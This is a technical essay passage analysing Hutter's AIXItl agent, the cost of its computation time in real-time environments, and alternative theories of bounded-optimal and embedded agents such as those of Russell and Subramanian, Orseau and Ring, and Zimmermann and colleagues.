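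The factor $2^l$ is an upper limit, because AIXItl discards programs without a proof and some of the others finish early. But many slow programs can remain if the programming language lets a program carry text that it never uses. A short loop that never outputs anything is trivially a valid approximation. If the loop takes $c$ bits, there are about $2^{l-c}$ ways to fill the remaining space, and each gives a different program that runs until the timer stops it. If $l_P$ is large enough for proofs about them, all of these programs stay on AIXItl's list, and the time per cycle still doubles with every extra bit of $l$. A better design could remove such duplicates, but the procedure in the theorem doesn't.

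### Preparation as elapsed time

The table leaves out the preparation before the first action, which takes on the order of $l_P^2 \cdot 2^{l_P}$ steps. In a waiting environment the preparation delays nothing. In a moving one the ticks go by while AIXItl checks possible proofs. On the same machine, the preparation takes these amounts of time:

| Proof length $l_P$ | Steps | Elapsed time |
|---|---|---|
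| 30 bits | $9.7 \times 10^{11}$ | 16 minutes |
| 40 bits | $1.8 \times 10^{15}$ | 20 days |
| 50 bits | $2.8 \times 10^{18}$ | 89 years |
| 60 bits | $4.2 \times 10^{21}$ | about 130,000 years |

Fifty bits are about six typed characters, too few for any proof of interest, and preparation at that length already takes 28 billion ticks. The lifetime of $2^{32}$ cycles that Hutter suggests imagining would last less than 14 years at one cycle per tick. An AIXItl that started preparing when such a lifetime began would still be preparing when it ended, even if each cycle fitted into a tick.

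There is a way around this, because AIXItl's preparation doesn't depend on the environment and could be finished before the agent is installed in the moving world. *Goedel Machines*, a paper on problem solvers that rewrite their own programs, describes this setup as independent of the problem and as accounting for almost all the work. The results would not become outdated, since a correct proof stays correct, and a single preparation could serve any number of agents with the same bounds. The delay would then affect the people waiting for the agent, but not the reward it earns after it is switched on. A comparison between installed agents can fairly leave out the preparation, but a comparison between ways to get a task done starting now should include it.

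### Is the factor only a constant?

A defender of AIXItl could repeat Hutter's point that $2^l$ is only a constant factor. Such factors matter little where inputs can grow without limit. An algorithm whose running time grows with the square of the input size will beat one whose time grows with the cube once the inputs are large enough, whatever their constant factors.

The length of a tick doesn't grow in this way. The factor slows every decision AIXItl makes, and the time available is the same for the last decision as for the first. In the bit game, AIXItl falls behind by almost 1 at every tick, so its total loss grows in proportion to time. A constant factor in computing time also doesn't become the same factor in reward. In the bit game, a delay 1,024 times as long makes the reward 2,048 times smaller. If the entire reward depended on one quick answer, the same delay could eliminate it.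 The delay might have no effect in a world that changes only once a year.

Several works on universal problem solvers criticise the use of $O(\cdot)$ notation to hide constant factors. *The New AI* calls the notation "somewhat misleading" in AIXItl's case. *POWERPLAY* (2011) explains that people don't use theoretically optimal solvers for everything because most real problems are so small that the constant slowdown may decide whether the method is feasible.

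The defence is stronger if we treat the factor as a statement about hardware. On a machine 1,024 times faster, AIXItl finishes in one tick in the bit game and earns 1 per tick, like the copying program. The copying program gains nothing from the extra speed because it already earned the maximum. So in a moving world, unlike in a race to finish a calculation, a slow agent can catch up completely with a given rival once both are fast enough.

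But the faster machine also makes better rivals possible. A policy that would have taken 1,024 ticks on the old machine now answers within one, and AIXItl still covers only candidates that need at most 1/1,024 of the machine's time. As the machine gets faster, AIXItl catches up with one fixed rival after another, but the best policy that the current machine can run may always stay ahead. A constant factor can belong in a theory of agents with deadlines if the theory accounts for the deadlines from the start. Russell and Subramanian's *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* does this with asymptotic bounded optimality, which extends the usual notion of optimality in complexity theory to agents in real-time environments. AIXItl's theorem includes no deadline for the agent, so there is nothing to compare the constant with.

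### One processor per candidate

The candidates don't depend on one another within a cycle, so AIXItl could run them all at the same time. With $l$ = 10 it would need about 1,024 processors, one for each program. After $t$ steps all the claims are ready, and the processors can find the highest by comparing claims in pairs, which takes ten rounds. If $t$ is slightly shorter than a tick, AIXItl answers at every tick. In the bit game it then earns 1 per tick and matches the copying program. With a separate processor for each of the roughly $10^{15}$ possible proofs of 50 bits, the preparation takes about 2,500 steps instead of 89 years.

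Parallel hardware solves the problem of elapsed time, but AIXItl now has 1,024 processors, while the theorem still compares it with policies that use one. A chess program with 1,024 processors could examine many more positions per tick, but the theorem would not cover it because its total number of steps per cycle exceeds $t$. For the theorem to cover it, AIXItl would have to give each candidate 1,024 processors, more than a million in total. AIXItl always needs $2^l$ times as many processors as its rivals. This doesn't matter where the rivals wouldn't benefit from more processors, as in the bit game, or where one calculation has to wait for the result of another, but many planning methods can use more processors very well.

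The number of processors AIXItl needs also becomes impossible quite soon as $l$ grows. With $l$ = 40 it would need about a trillion. With $l$ = 100 it would need $1.3 \times 10^{30}$, and if each weighed a gram, they would have more than 200 times the mass of the Earth. If each also took up a cubic centimetre, they would fill a ball with a radius of about 67,000 kilometres. Light needs more than 0.2 seconds to travel from the surface of that ball to its centre, so AIXItl could not collect the claims within a tick of a tenth of a second.

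Katayama raises a related doubt. The real world is vast, and things happen in all parts of it at once. UCAI, his alternative to AIXItl, has to simulate the environment many times in each cycle, and he finds it unnatural to assume that the agent's computer is as parallel as the world around it.

Running 1,024 copies of AIXItl with staggered starts, as Riemer and colleagues do with their agents, would produce an answer at every tick. If all the copies started together, their answers would arrive together, and all but one would be wasted. Even with staggered starts, each answer would respond to a bit that is 1,024 ticks old.

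| Use of the processors | Ticks from percept to answer | Reward per tick |
|---|---|---|
| One processor runs all candidates in turn | 1,024 | 0.0005 |
| 1,024 processors run staggered copies of AIXItl | 1,024 | 0.5 |
| 1,024 processors run one candidate each | 1 | 1 |

Running AIXItl's candidate programs in parallel shortens the delay itself. Parallel computation may shorten it less for the neural networks of Riemer and colleagues, because each layer needs the output of the one before.

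### A small factor and a huge constant

The last reply relies on the method mentioned earlier that avoids the factor $2^l$. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) describes how the method can speed up any given program.

The method starts with a program $p^*$, or another exact specification of a function, and an input $x$. It looks for faster programs that compute the same function. Three processes run side by side.

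- One process gets 10 percent of the time and goes through all possible proofs. It looks for proofs that some program $p$ always gives the same output as $p^*$ and that its running time never exceeds a bound $t_p(x)$. It adds each such pair of program and bound to a list.
- Another gets 10 percent and calculates the bounds on the list for the current input, to find out which program is fastest.
- The last gets 80 percent and runs the program that currently has the lowest bound, first for one step, then for 2, 4, 8 and so on, starting again each time. It stops when the program produces an output.

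For every program $p$ that has such a proof, the total time is at most

$$
5 \cdot t_p(x) \;+\; d_p \cdot \mathrm{time}_{t_p}(x) \;+\; c_p ,
$$

where $\mathrm{time}_{t_p}(x)$ is the time needed to calculate the bound. The 5 comes from the repeated starts. The final run may be twice as long as necessary, and all the runs together take up to twice as long as the final one. This makes a factor of 4, and dividing by 80 percent gives 5. The two constants are

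$$
d_p = 40 \cdot 2^{\,\ell(p)+\ell(t_p)}, \qquad c_p = 40 \cdot 2^{\,\ell(\mathrm{proof})+1} \cdot O\bigl(\ell(\mathrm{proof})^2\bigr).
$$

Neither depends on the input. Hutter calls the values he obtains tremendous and remarks that his paper could serve as another warning about $O(\cdot)$ notation, in which even $10^{42}$ counts as a constant of order 1.

$c_p$ matters less for an agent that acts many times, because the search through proofs doesn't depend on the input. The search can continue from one decision to the next, so the agent has to do it only once. The method also works with an agent's streams of inputs and outputs, with a slightly larger $d_p$. But the search is still long. For a 50-bit proof, $c_p$ is about $2.3 \times 10^{20}$ steps if we take the order of magnitude as exact. That is about 7,100 years on the machine above, 80 times as long as AIXItl's preparation with the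 same proof length.

The middle term recurs with every new input because the bound must be recalculated. Suppose the program and the formula for its time bound are 10 bits each, and calculating the bound takes 100 steps. The term is then 4.2 billion steps, or 42 ticks per decision. AIXItl with $l$ = 10 can cover a program that needs 97,656 steps and still answer within one tick. The newer method's guarantee is therefore worse than AIXItl's for short, quick programs, but it becomes better for programs that take so long to run that the time spent calculating the bound hardly matters.

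Even a factor of 5 is too slow for some worlds. If the copying program used a full tick and the other two terms were zero, the method would answer after five ticks and earn 0.1 per tick instead of 1. The factor does no harm if the program needs less than a fifth of a tick. Hutter could reduce it to just above 4 by giving more time to the third process, but this would make the constants larger. *Goedel Machines* states a factor just above 1. With any factor above 1, the method misses the deadline if the program uses the whole tick.

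More fundamentally, the method finds fast ways to compute a given function, while AIXItl looks for good actions. *Goedel Machines* notes that AIXItl can maximise expected reward and the method cannot. One can combine the two by using AIXItl's decision procedure as $p^*$. The method then looks for a faster program that provably chooses the same action as AIXItl on every history. The copying program doesn't qualify, even though it is the best policy for the bit game, because AIXItl would act differently in other environments. Neither theorem implies that a much faster program with exactly AIXItl's behaviour exists. One could instead specify the function "output the latest bit", and the method would find a fast program for it, but writing that specification requires already knowing what the agent should do.

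Hutter acknowledges these limits. He writes that his theorem doesn't help at all with poorly specified problems, and he compares his method with a well-known matrix multiplication algorithm that is faster in theory but that nobody uses, because the ordinary method is faster at every practical size. He ends by asking whether searching for the asymptotically fastest programs typically leads to programs that are slow on inputs of practical size. Based on Levin search, matrix multiplication and his own algorithm, he suggests that it does, though he adds that this may only reflect our inability to do better.

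## Could AIXItl learn that its own computation takes time?

AIXItl could learn how a constant delay affects its rewards, but it could not make its decisions any faster. A constant delay looks to the agent like any other regularity of the world, and the universal mixture gives reasonable weight to worlds with that regularity. The length of the delay depends on a procedure that AIXItl repeats in every cycle, whatever it has learned.

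### A delay as a fact about the world

An AIXItl that needs D ticks per decision faces the environment μ(D), in which the world μ advances D ticks per cycle. To write a program for μ(D), one takes a program for μ and adds a loop that runs it for D ticks and supplies the default action until the last one. The loop is the same for every delay, so

$$
K(\mu(D)) \;\le\; K(\mu) + K(D) + c ,
$$

where $K$ is again the length of the shortest program and $c$ is the length of the loop, including the default action.

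Encoding the delay D in a program takes few bits. In the bit-copying game, D was 1,024, which has eleven binary digits. Ten zeros in front of them can indicate how many digits the program should read, for a total of 21 bits. Doubling D adds only two more bits.

Those 21 bits make the program's weight about two million times smaller, but the agent can make up for this quite quickly. *Embedded World-Models*, written by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explains why. A predictor that uses Bayes' rule gives more weight to whichever hypothesis has predicted best. Its total loss therefore exceeds that of any one hypothesis by at most an amount set by the logarithm of that hypothesis's initial weight. In Hutter's bound on squared prediction errors, 21 bits add at most 21·ln 2, or about 14.6, over the agent's lifetime.

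MIRI notes that the known optimality results for AIXI's actions require the true environment to be among the agent's hypotheses, which is a stronger condition than predicting well. A constant delay doesn't violate this requirement, because μ(D) is computable whenever μ is.

The agent may not even need to work out D. In the earlier example, the lamp changes colour at every tick. An AIXItl that looks at it once every 1,024 ticks sees red every time, and red is also the right button whenever its answer takes effect. "The lamp is always red" is a simpler description than the true one. This AIXItl could learn to press the right button without any notion of ticks or the computer it runs on.

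### Which part of AIXItl does the learning?

AIXItl itself has no model of the world and only compares the claims of its candidate policies. It can learn a delay only if one of those policies suits μ(D) and can justify a high claim.

A candidate can do this with a single hypothesis. Its value is a sum over all environment programs that fit the history, and no term in the sum is negative, so any one term is a valid lower bound. Let $q$ be a program for μ(D), and let $R(p,q)$ be the reward that policy $p$ would still earn in it. If $q$ fits the history $h$, then

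$$
V_k^{p}(h) \;\ge\; 2^{-\ell(q)}\, R(p,q) .
$$

The candidate can contain a copy of $q$, claim the number on the right as long as $q$ fits the percepts so far, and claim 0 after that. Suppose one candidate for the lamp assumes a delay of one tick, and another assumes that the lamp is always red. The first percept that contradicts the one-tick delay permanently reduces the first candidate's claim to 0. The second candidate keeps its claim and wins the vote, unless a third candidate claims more.

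This works if the candidate can calculate $R(p,q)$, or a lower bound on it, within its $t$ steps. That is easy for the lamp but could be very hard for a busy road, where the candidate has to predict what the traffic will look like D ticks later. If AIXItl uses its full allowance on a machine with $S$ steps per tick, its delay is $D = 2^l \cdot t / S$ ticks. A candidate that simulates the world up to the moment its action takes effect can therefore spend only

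$$
\frac{t}{D} \;=\; \frac{S}{2^{l}}
$$

steps on each simulated tick. With $l$ = 20 and 100 million steps per tick, this is 95 steps. Raising $t$ doesn't help, because the delay grows in the same proportion. Candidates can only cope with a long delay if the world allows shortcuts, as the lamp does.

Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, raises a more basic doubt. He describes a predictor, giving AIXItl as an example, that considers only environment programs shorter than $l$ bits that run for at most $t$ steps per turn. The predictor itself needs more than $t$ steps per turn, and so does any world that contains it, so it would assign probability zero to its own existence.

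The argument applies to the bounded mixture $\xi^{tl}$, the design that Hutter gave up, but not to the agent of the theorem, because the value of that agent's candidates depends on the full mixture. Even for the bounded mixture the harm may be small, since it may predict every percept correctly although it excludes the true description of its world. A short, fast program cannot simulate a real lamp and the computer watching it, but it can still print "red" in every cycle.

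### Why AIXItl cannot think less

The number of steps that AIXItl spends on its candidates in cycle $k$ is

$$
N_k \;=\; \sum_{p \,\in\, \text{list}} \min\bigl(\mathrm{steps}_p(h_k),\, t\bigr),
$$

where the list contains all the candidates it has kept and $\mathrm{steps}_p(h_k)$ is the number of steps that $p$ would need on the current history. The chosen action does not appear in the formula, because AIXItl chooses it only when the sum is complete.

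A candidate that detects an emergency can't interrupt the others, because it outputs only an action and a claim, and neither can end the cycle early. It can't shorten the next cycle either, since the three bounds are fixed from the start. AIXItl has nothing like the gate of Muppidi and colleagues, so even a candidate that had worked out exactly how harmful the delay is could not use this to reduce the delay.

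There is a small exception if AIXItl answers as soon as its last candidate has finished, instead of always using the full allowance. $N_k$ then depends on the history, which includes AIXItl's earlier actions. In speed chess, for example, trading pieces could lead to positions that many candidates evaluate quickly. A waiting environment can represent this dependence by including a copy of the agent, as described earlier, which takes few bits for AIXItl. In principle, a candidate could then justify a higher claim for steering toward positions that take less time to evaluate.

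But the endless loops mentioned earlier limit how much time this can save. If the shortest loop is 5 bits long and $l$ is 10, the list contains at least 32 such loops. In the bit-copying game, where each candidate may use a full tick, AIXItl would still need at least 32 ticks per decision on every history.

### A box with a thermometer

Computation uses energy as well as time, and the energy ends up as heat. Soares uses this fact in his Heating Up game. An agent faces a box of ten prizes and may take one with action P. It can also try action X, which opens the box and yields all ten, but X requires reversing a hash, which takes an enormous amount of computation even though computing the hash is easy. The box contains a thermometer and destroys its prizes if the agent gets too hot.

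| | Action P | Action X |
|---|---|---|
| Agent stays cool | 1 | 10 |
| Agent overheats | 0 | 0 |

The agent's action determines the column, and its computation determines the row. Soares concludes that Shane Legg and Hutter's intelligence measure can't express the game. The measure adds up an agent's rewards in all computable environments, giving more weight to simpler ones. All of these environments receive only the agent's actions.

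AIXItl's row is the same in every cycle. If running all its candidates makes the computer too hot, it earns 0 whatever it does, and it can learn this quite easily. A trivial program that always takes P earns 1. AIXItl may have that program on its list and may even select it, but the heat from running the candidates has already removed the prizes. If the thermometer is set to allow that much heat, AIXItl could do very well, because one of its $2^l$ candidates might already contain the string that reverses the hash.

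Soares also devised a version in which a second player holds the thermometer. Both players earn 2 if they cooperate. The agent can earn 3 by exploiting a partner who cooperates, but only after a long calculation. If the partner defects, both earn 1. A cautious partner defects whenever the agent heats up, so AIXItl earns 1, while a simple program that always cooperates earns 2.

### Would a heat sensor help?

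One reply is to give the agent a heat sensor and let it learn from experience which actions go with a high temperature. Soares accepted that an agent with a high score on Legg and Hutter's measure might succeed if the game had a channel for heat. But he thought AIXItl would almost certainly fail, because it cannot consider limiting its computation for a few cycles.

He is right about the sensor. AIXItl would see much the same high reading after every action and learn that its actions don't affect it. A channel in the other direction would be more useful, because it would let the agent set how much the machine computes in the next cycle. But that agent would no longer be AIXItl, because it would skip some candidates in a short cycle. One of those might have had the highest claim, so the proof of the theorem would fail for that cycle.

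Another reply is that constant heat hides the agent's intentions. In the two-player version, a partner facing an agent that is always hot learns nothing from the thermometer. If the agent mostly cooperates, the partner would do better to ignore the heat and cooperate too. This helps AIXItl only if the partner is willing to change its rule, and a box with a thermometer has a fixed rule.

A better solution is to let AIXItl's action be a small program, which the computer runs while AIXItl is paused. In the bit-copying game, AIXItl could submit the copying program to run for a million ticks. It would think for 1,024 ticks, earning nothing, and then collect a million rewards, an average of 0.999 per tick instead of 0.0005. In the Heating Up game, it could submit "wait until the computer has cooled down, then take P" and earn 1, provided that the box isn't watching while AIXItl thinks.

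AIXItl's procedure stays the same in this arrangement, and the theorem still applies, because the computer that runs the small program is part of the environment. Each decision takes as long as before, but AIXItl can learn to make fewer of them. Someone has to build the interface, and the first long wait for an action has to be tolerable. Soares's prediction therefore holds when an action is a single move, but not for every way of connecting AIXItl to a machine.

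### Effects on the agent's own computer

Orseau and Ring go further than Soares in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*. They propose a theory in which the environment computes the agent, and they count it as an advantage that such an agent could improve the physical device it runs on. They write that AIXI and AIXItl, as currently defined, can neither predict nor control such effects. They also hold that neither agent can make predictions about its own code and memory, even in principle.

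The constant delay is already a partial counterexample, because it is an effect of the device and AIXItl can predict its consequences. A change in the device's speed can be just as predictable. Suppose the bit-copying game has a switch that makes AIXItl's computer 1,024 times faster for the next hundred cycles. After pressing it, AIXItl answers within one tick, and copying the latest bit earns 1 per cycle instead of 0.5. To AIXItl, it is an ordinary regularity that copying works after the switch is pressed. Some environment program in the mixture produces this regularity, and after a few trials, a candidate that presses the switch could justify a higher claim than one that doesn't. AIXItl would then control the speed of its own computer without representing the computer as its own.

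AIXItl would not value the speed itself, though. Suppose it earns a reward of 1 per cycle on a slow computer that takes 1,024 ticks per cycle, and 0.9 per cycle on a fast one that takes one tick. With a fixed number of cycles ahead of it, AIXItl stays with the slow computer because the reward per cycle is higher, even though it earns about 0.001 per tick instead of 0.9. It can learn that switching computers changes its rewards per cycle, but its goal leaves out how long each cycle takes.

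Orseau and Ring have a stronger case about changes to the agent's program. The formula for a policy's value assumes that the policy chooses every action up to the last cycle. MIRI describes AIXI as treating the environment as if it had a slot for the agent. The mixture does include programs that ignore the agent's actions after some event and follow a built-in replacement, so the mixture can imitate the consequences of new code. But a permanent replacement happens only once, and AIXItl has no earlier experience of it to learn from. The speed switch is easier to learn about because its effect wears off and AIXItl can try it again.

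### Agents that predict their own actions

AIXI's mixture predicts percepts and takes the actions as given. In more recent theories, the agent also predicts its own actions, which might seem to be what it needs to understand its own slowness.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, study the most direct change, a "joint AIXI" that treats the whole history, both actions and percepts, as the output of one unknown program. This makes learning harder, even in their simplest environment, where each percept repeats the agent's last action, 0 or 1. For some sequences of actions, the probability that joint AIXI's model gives to the true percepts falls toward zero as the history grows. AIXI's usual mixture always keeps that probability above some fixed positive number.

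The damaging action sequences are uncomputable, and Wyeth and Hutter assume that an adversary picks them. They don't know whether joint AIXI would ever choose such a sequence itself. They also show that rescaling the model's probabilities to add up to 1 at each point lets it learn any deterministic environment, whatever actions are taken.

None of this concerns how long an action takes. The history in Wyeth and Hutter is a string of actions and percepts, with no symbol for the number of steps between them. If each percept included a clock reading, joint AIXI could learn to predict it, but so could ordinary AIXI. In any case, neither agent has a finite running time to predict, because no computer can carry out its calculation.

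Wyeth and Hutter think more highly of reflective AIXI, an earlier design that consults a hypothetical device called a reflective oracle. The device answers questions about programs, including programs that use the device, and answers at random where a definite answer would lead to a contradiction. This lets an agent form hypotheses that describe the agent itself. Wyeth and Hutter say the design's one serious limitation is that it is still a "computationally unbounded model of intelligence". It is therefore unclear how such an agent would treat improvements to itself, since an agent with unlimited computation has nothing to gain from a faster processor.

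*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) builds on the same device. Its agents hold beliefs about whole universes, each including the agent's own policy and its surroundings, and they predict their own actions as well as their percepts. This mainly helps when dealing with similar agents. Suppose two identical copies play a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. An agent that models only the other player defects, but one that also predicts itself can treat its own choice as evidence about its copy's choice, and cooperate.

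Here the agent learns only one thing about itself, which action it will take. The framework, as Meulemans and colleagues introduce it, does not treat running time as an event that the agent predicts or influences. Two identical copies of the agent would also take equally long to decide, but their rewards in the dilemma depend only on their choices.

Self-prediction could still save computing time. Self-AIXI, a related agent that Wyeth and Hutter discuss, is uncertain about its own policy and looks only one action ahead, whereas AIXI plans up to its last cycle. An approximation that works this way might need much less computation per decision than one that searches every possible sequence of actions. The saving would earn reward only if the universe in the agent's hypotheses responded to how long the agent computes as well as to what it does.

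## What guarantees are possible when slowness has a cost?

Theories that penalize an agent for its thinking time can still define a best agent, usually as the one with the highest average reward. This agent has the same time limit as the agents it is compared with, so it needs no extra factor of $2^l$ in computation time, and the comparison is based on reward rather than on claims about reward. But an agent that is best on average can do badly in particular environments, and the definition rarely provides a way to find that agent.

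| Approach | What the best agent achieves | Rivals it covers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIXItl's theorem | Highest claim on every history | Provably valid policies within the three bounds | Ignores AIXItl's own computing time |
| Time budget with a default action | Highest average utility | All programs with the same time and memory | No general way to find it |
| Agent and environment run simultaneously | Smallest worst-case loss | A chosen family of finite machines | No way to find it, and the loss may be large |
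| Environment runs the agent | Highest average utility | All initial programs up to a given length | Needs a model of the whole world |
| Time counts in the score | Highest score on a test | All agents that take the test | Depends on how long the test lasts |

### A budget with a default action

Russell and Subramanian distinguish computable behaviour, which some program eventually produces, from feasible behaviour, which some program produces on time on a given machine. Their example is chess under tournament rules on a personal computer. A program could find the best move by searching every line of play to the end, but its clock would run out first. They call an agent "calculatively rational" if it eventually returns the action that would have been right when it started thinking, which comes close to describing AIXItl. They note that a calculatively rational chess program may take 10⁵⁰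 times too long.

Their alternative is to fix the machine and ask for the best program it can run. At each tick, the machine executes a limited number of the program's instructions. If the program has not decided by then, a default action applies and the program continues at the next tick. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program for the same machine has higher expected utility in the given environments. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold about $2^{67{,}000{,}000}$ different programs. At least one of them has the best expected results in tournament chess, but nobody knows which.

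Orseau and Ring combine this idea with Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence across all computable environments. They allow each policy $\tilde t$ steps per interaction and $\tilde l$ bits of memory. The memory has to hold both the program and its working data. In each cycle, the policy outputs an action and also the policy that will run in the next cycle, so it can store what it has learned or rewrite itself completely. If it doesn't finish within $\tilde t$ steps, default values replace its output. In the notation used so far, the best policy is

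$$
\pi^{*} \;=\; \arg\max_{\pi_1 \in \Pi^{\tilde t,\tilde l}} V(\pi_1, \varnothing),
$$

$$
V(\pi_k, h) \;=\; \sum_{y,\,\pi'} \pi_k(y,\pi' \mid x_{k-1}) \,\sum_{x} \rho(x \mid h\,y)\,\bigl[\,\gamma_k\, u(hyx) + V(\pi', hyx)\,\bigr].
$$

Here $\Pi^{\tilde t,\tilde l}$ is the set of policies within the limits, and $\varnothing$ is the empty history. The first factor is the probability that the current policy outputs action $y$ and successor $\pi'$ after receiving the latest percept. The second is the probability of the next percept $x$ under a universal distribution ρ. The utility $u$ of the history is between 0 and 1, and $\gamma_k$ is the weight of cycle $k$. The value of a policy is therefore the average of its utility now and the value of its successors later.

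A best policy must exist, because only finitely many programs fit into $\tilde l$ bits and each has a single numerical value. Hutter doubted that his original ideal, a best agent within the time limit $t$, exists. Orseau and Ring get a best agent within their limits by ranking policies on a single average instead of on the policies' own value estimates for every history.

The policy π* is a computable program, since it runs within $\tilde t$ steps, but Orseau and Ring note that its definition is uncomputable. Identifying π* would require comparing values that depend on infinitely many environment programs, some of which never finish. By contrast, Hutter specifies the whole procedure for AIXItl, but it takes far too long to run.

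π* can also fail in some worlds despite having the best average. Suppose the memory has room for only one of two skills, and each skill earns 1 in the world that needs it and 0 in the other. If ρ gives the first world a probability of 0.7, π* has the first skill and averages 0.7. In the second world it earns 0, while a policy with the second skill earns 1. AIXItl's theorem covers every history, but it compares only the values that programs claim.

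In the bit-copying game, this approach ranks the agents sensibly if one interaction is one tick. An agent that works like AIXItl could store its intermediate results and spread its computation over 1,024 ticks, but its average would then be far below the copying program's.

### When one can find the best program

Russell and Subramanian show how to find a bounded-optimal program for a very simple machine. The machine has a list of decision procedures, each with a known running time and a known expected reward for its recommendation. A program runs some of these procedures in sequence, and when time is up, the machine takes the best recommendation so far.

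One of their examples has three procedures, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and have qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. If the deadline is known to be 6 seconds, the best program runs only the second procedure and earns 0.5. If every second instead reduces the reward by a fixed amount, the best program runs the one procedure with the highest quality after that deduction.

Now suppose the deadline is equally likely to come at any moment in the first ten seconds. The third procedure alone finishes in time in 30% of cases, so it earns 0.21 on average. Running the first and then the second earns 0.2 if the deadline comes between 2 and 7 seconds, and 0.5 if it comes later. This averages 0.25, the best possible here. In a simulated mail-sorting machine, where the next letter arrives at an unpredictable time, the best sequence of procedures did about 7% better than the best single procedure when around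 six letters arrived per minute.

Russell and Subramanian also define a weaker guarantee that allows for a constant factor. Write $V(p, M)$ for the value of program $p$ on machine $M$, and $kM$ for a machine that is $k$ times faster. In the version for average performance, a program is asymptotically bounded-optimal if some constant $k$ exists such that

$$
V(p, kM) \;\ge\; V(p', M) \quad \text{for every program } p' .
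$$

They speed up the machine instead of giving the program more time because extra time has no fixed meaning for a program that sets its own stopping time.

A single program can meet this condition for any deadline. It runs the programs that would be best for deadlines of 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds, and so on, one after another. In the example, on a machine four times as fast, it reaches quality 0.2 after half a second and 0.7 after 2.75 seconds. The best sequence on the original machine reaches 0.2 after 2 seconds and 0.5 after 7, so the universal program's quality is never lower at the same elapsed time. It needs a signal that time is up, or a target quality at which to stop.

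AIXItl satisfies the same inequality against its own candidates, with $k = 2^l$, in the favourable case where the environment is known, the claims are exact, each candidate needs at most one tick, and the preparation is complete. Russell and Subramanian's factor of 4 is far smaller, but their method starts with the best program for each fixed deadline, while AIXItl starts with no good programs.

### Two machines that never stop

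Zimmermann and colleagues replace Hutter's two Turing machines, which take turns, with two Moore machines that run simultaneously. A Moore machine has a finite number of states. At each tick it reads an input symbol, moves to a new state and outputs that state's symbol, which the other machine reads at the next tick. An agent can still make a long calculation by passing through many states, but the environment receives an output from each of them, which may just repeat the agent's last action.

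The copying program from the bit game needs only two states, one for each bit. A slower machine that gave the same answers after passing through a thousand other states would score worse. Finding the same action faster is therefore an improvement here, and Zimmermann and colleagues call it self-improvement.

They then choose a family of agents and a family of environments. An agent's loss in an environment is the best score that any agent in the family achieves there minus its own score. A Gödel agent is an agent whose largest loss is as small as possible:

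$$
A^{*} \;=\; \arg\min_{A}\; \max_{E}\; \Bigl[\,\max_{A'} \text{score}(A',E) \;-\; \text{score}(A,E)\Bigr].
$$

This agent can differ from the one with the highest average. Suppose there are three agents and two equally likely worlds, one fast and one slow, with these invented scores:

| Agent | Fast world | Slow world | Average score | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflex | 10 | 3 | 6.5 | 7 |
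| Planner | 0 | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| Mixed | 6 | 6 | 6 | 4 |

Reflex has the highest average, but Mixed is the Gödel agent because it never falls more than 4 points short. Mixed isn't the best agent in either world, so the guarantee is much weaker than dominance.

A Gödel agent exists whenever the families of agents and environments are both finite. If there are infinitely many environments, one also exists if the scores stay within fixed limits. With infinitely many agents, there may be none, because ever larger machines could keep reducing the largest loss without reaching a minimum. But for every ε above 0, some agent's largest loss is within ε of the infimum. Zimmermann and colleagues suspect that penalizing agents for the space their states take up would restore an exact minimum, but they leave this question for future work.

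Their preferred score also removes the need for a last cycle $m$. It is the probability that the agent avoids some disaster forever, so it always lies between 0 and 1. In their example, an insurance company starts with a capital of 1 and has a steady income and random claims of a certain size and frequency. It has a 96% chance of never going bankrupt.

The researchers ran a small simulation with 500 random environments of five states each. For each agent size from two to eight states, they drew 100,000 random agents and ran each one in every environment for 100 steps. Agents with more states had a smaller estimated Gödel loss, but each additional state helped less than the one before. Even the lowest loss was more than 5 points on a scale from 0 to 10.

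The diminishing returns may partly reflect the sampling. With six possible inputs, four outputs and a fixed start state, there are only 65,536 two-state agents but about 10⁴⁸ eight-state agents. A random sample of 100,000 can include most of the two-state agents but almost none of the eight-state ones, so it may miss much better large agents. Zimmermann and colleagues call the result preliminary and offer no method for constructing a Gödel agent.

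### Letting the environment run the agent

Giving an agent a time budget means assuming that it runs on a separate machine whose speed someone has chosen. Orseau and Ring remove this assumption in two stages.

The first step is to store the agent's program and memory in the environment, which can read and change both. In each cycle, the agent proposes its next policy, and the environment determines which policy it actually gets. Separate actions and percepts are unnecessary because the environment can read the agent's choices directly from the agent's memory and write new information there. But a separate machine still carries out the agent's computation. It returns every result immediately, no matter how much computation this takes, unless one adds a limit such as $\tilde t$.

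Next, Orseau and Ring let the environment do this computation too. The rules that move everything else in the world also move the agent from one state of its calculation to the next. The parameter $\tilde t$ used to specify how much a separate machine could compute before the world moved on. With no separate machine, there is nothing left for it to limit, and the number of steps an agent completes before a car reaches it depends on the physics of the agent's world. The definition becomes

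$$
\pi^{*} \;=\; \arg\max_{\pi_1 \in \Pi^{\tilde l}} V(\pi_1), \qquad
V(\pi_{<k}) \;=\; \sum_{\pi_k} \rho(\pi_k \mid \pi_{<k})\,\bigl[\,\gamma_k\,u(\pi_{1:k}) + V(\pi_{1:k})\,\bigr],
$$

where $\pi_k$ is the content of the agent's part of the world at moment $k$, and $\pi_{<k}$ is the sequence of its earlier contents. The distribution ρ now covers both the world's changes and the agent's thinking. The limit $\tilde l$ applies only to the initial program, which could otherwise be infinitely long. The agent may grow later if its world allows it.

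Orseau and Ring illustrate this with a cellular automaton, such as Conway's Game of Life, a grid of on/off cells in which each cell's next state depends on its own state and those of its eight neighbours. The agent starts as a square of cells, part of which forms its "heart", and it earns a reward of 1 for each step the heart is intact. Small moving patterns called gliders can destroy the heart. A glider moves one cell diagonally every four steps, so an agent that detects one 25 cells away has about 100 steps to respond. The cells that compute the response follow the same rules as the glider, so a slow method of escape fails without any separate penalty for slowness.

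For the same reason, this measure would compare AIXItl with the copying program at their own speeds, which AIXItl's theorem doesn't do.

### The environment that pays everyone else

If an environment can read an agent's program, no agent can match every other agent in all environments. Orseau and Ring prove this by constructing, for any agent π, an environment that recognises π and gives it a reward of 0 at every step, while giving every other agent a reward of 1. Learning cannot help π, because its reward depends on its program, not its actions.

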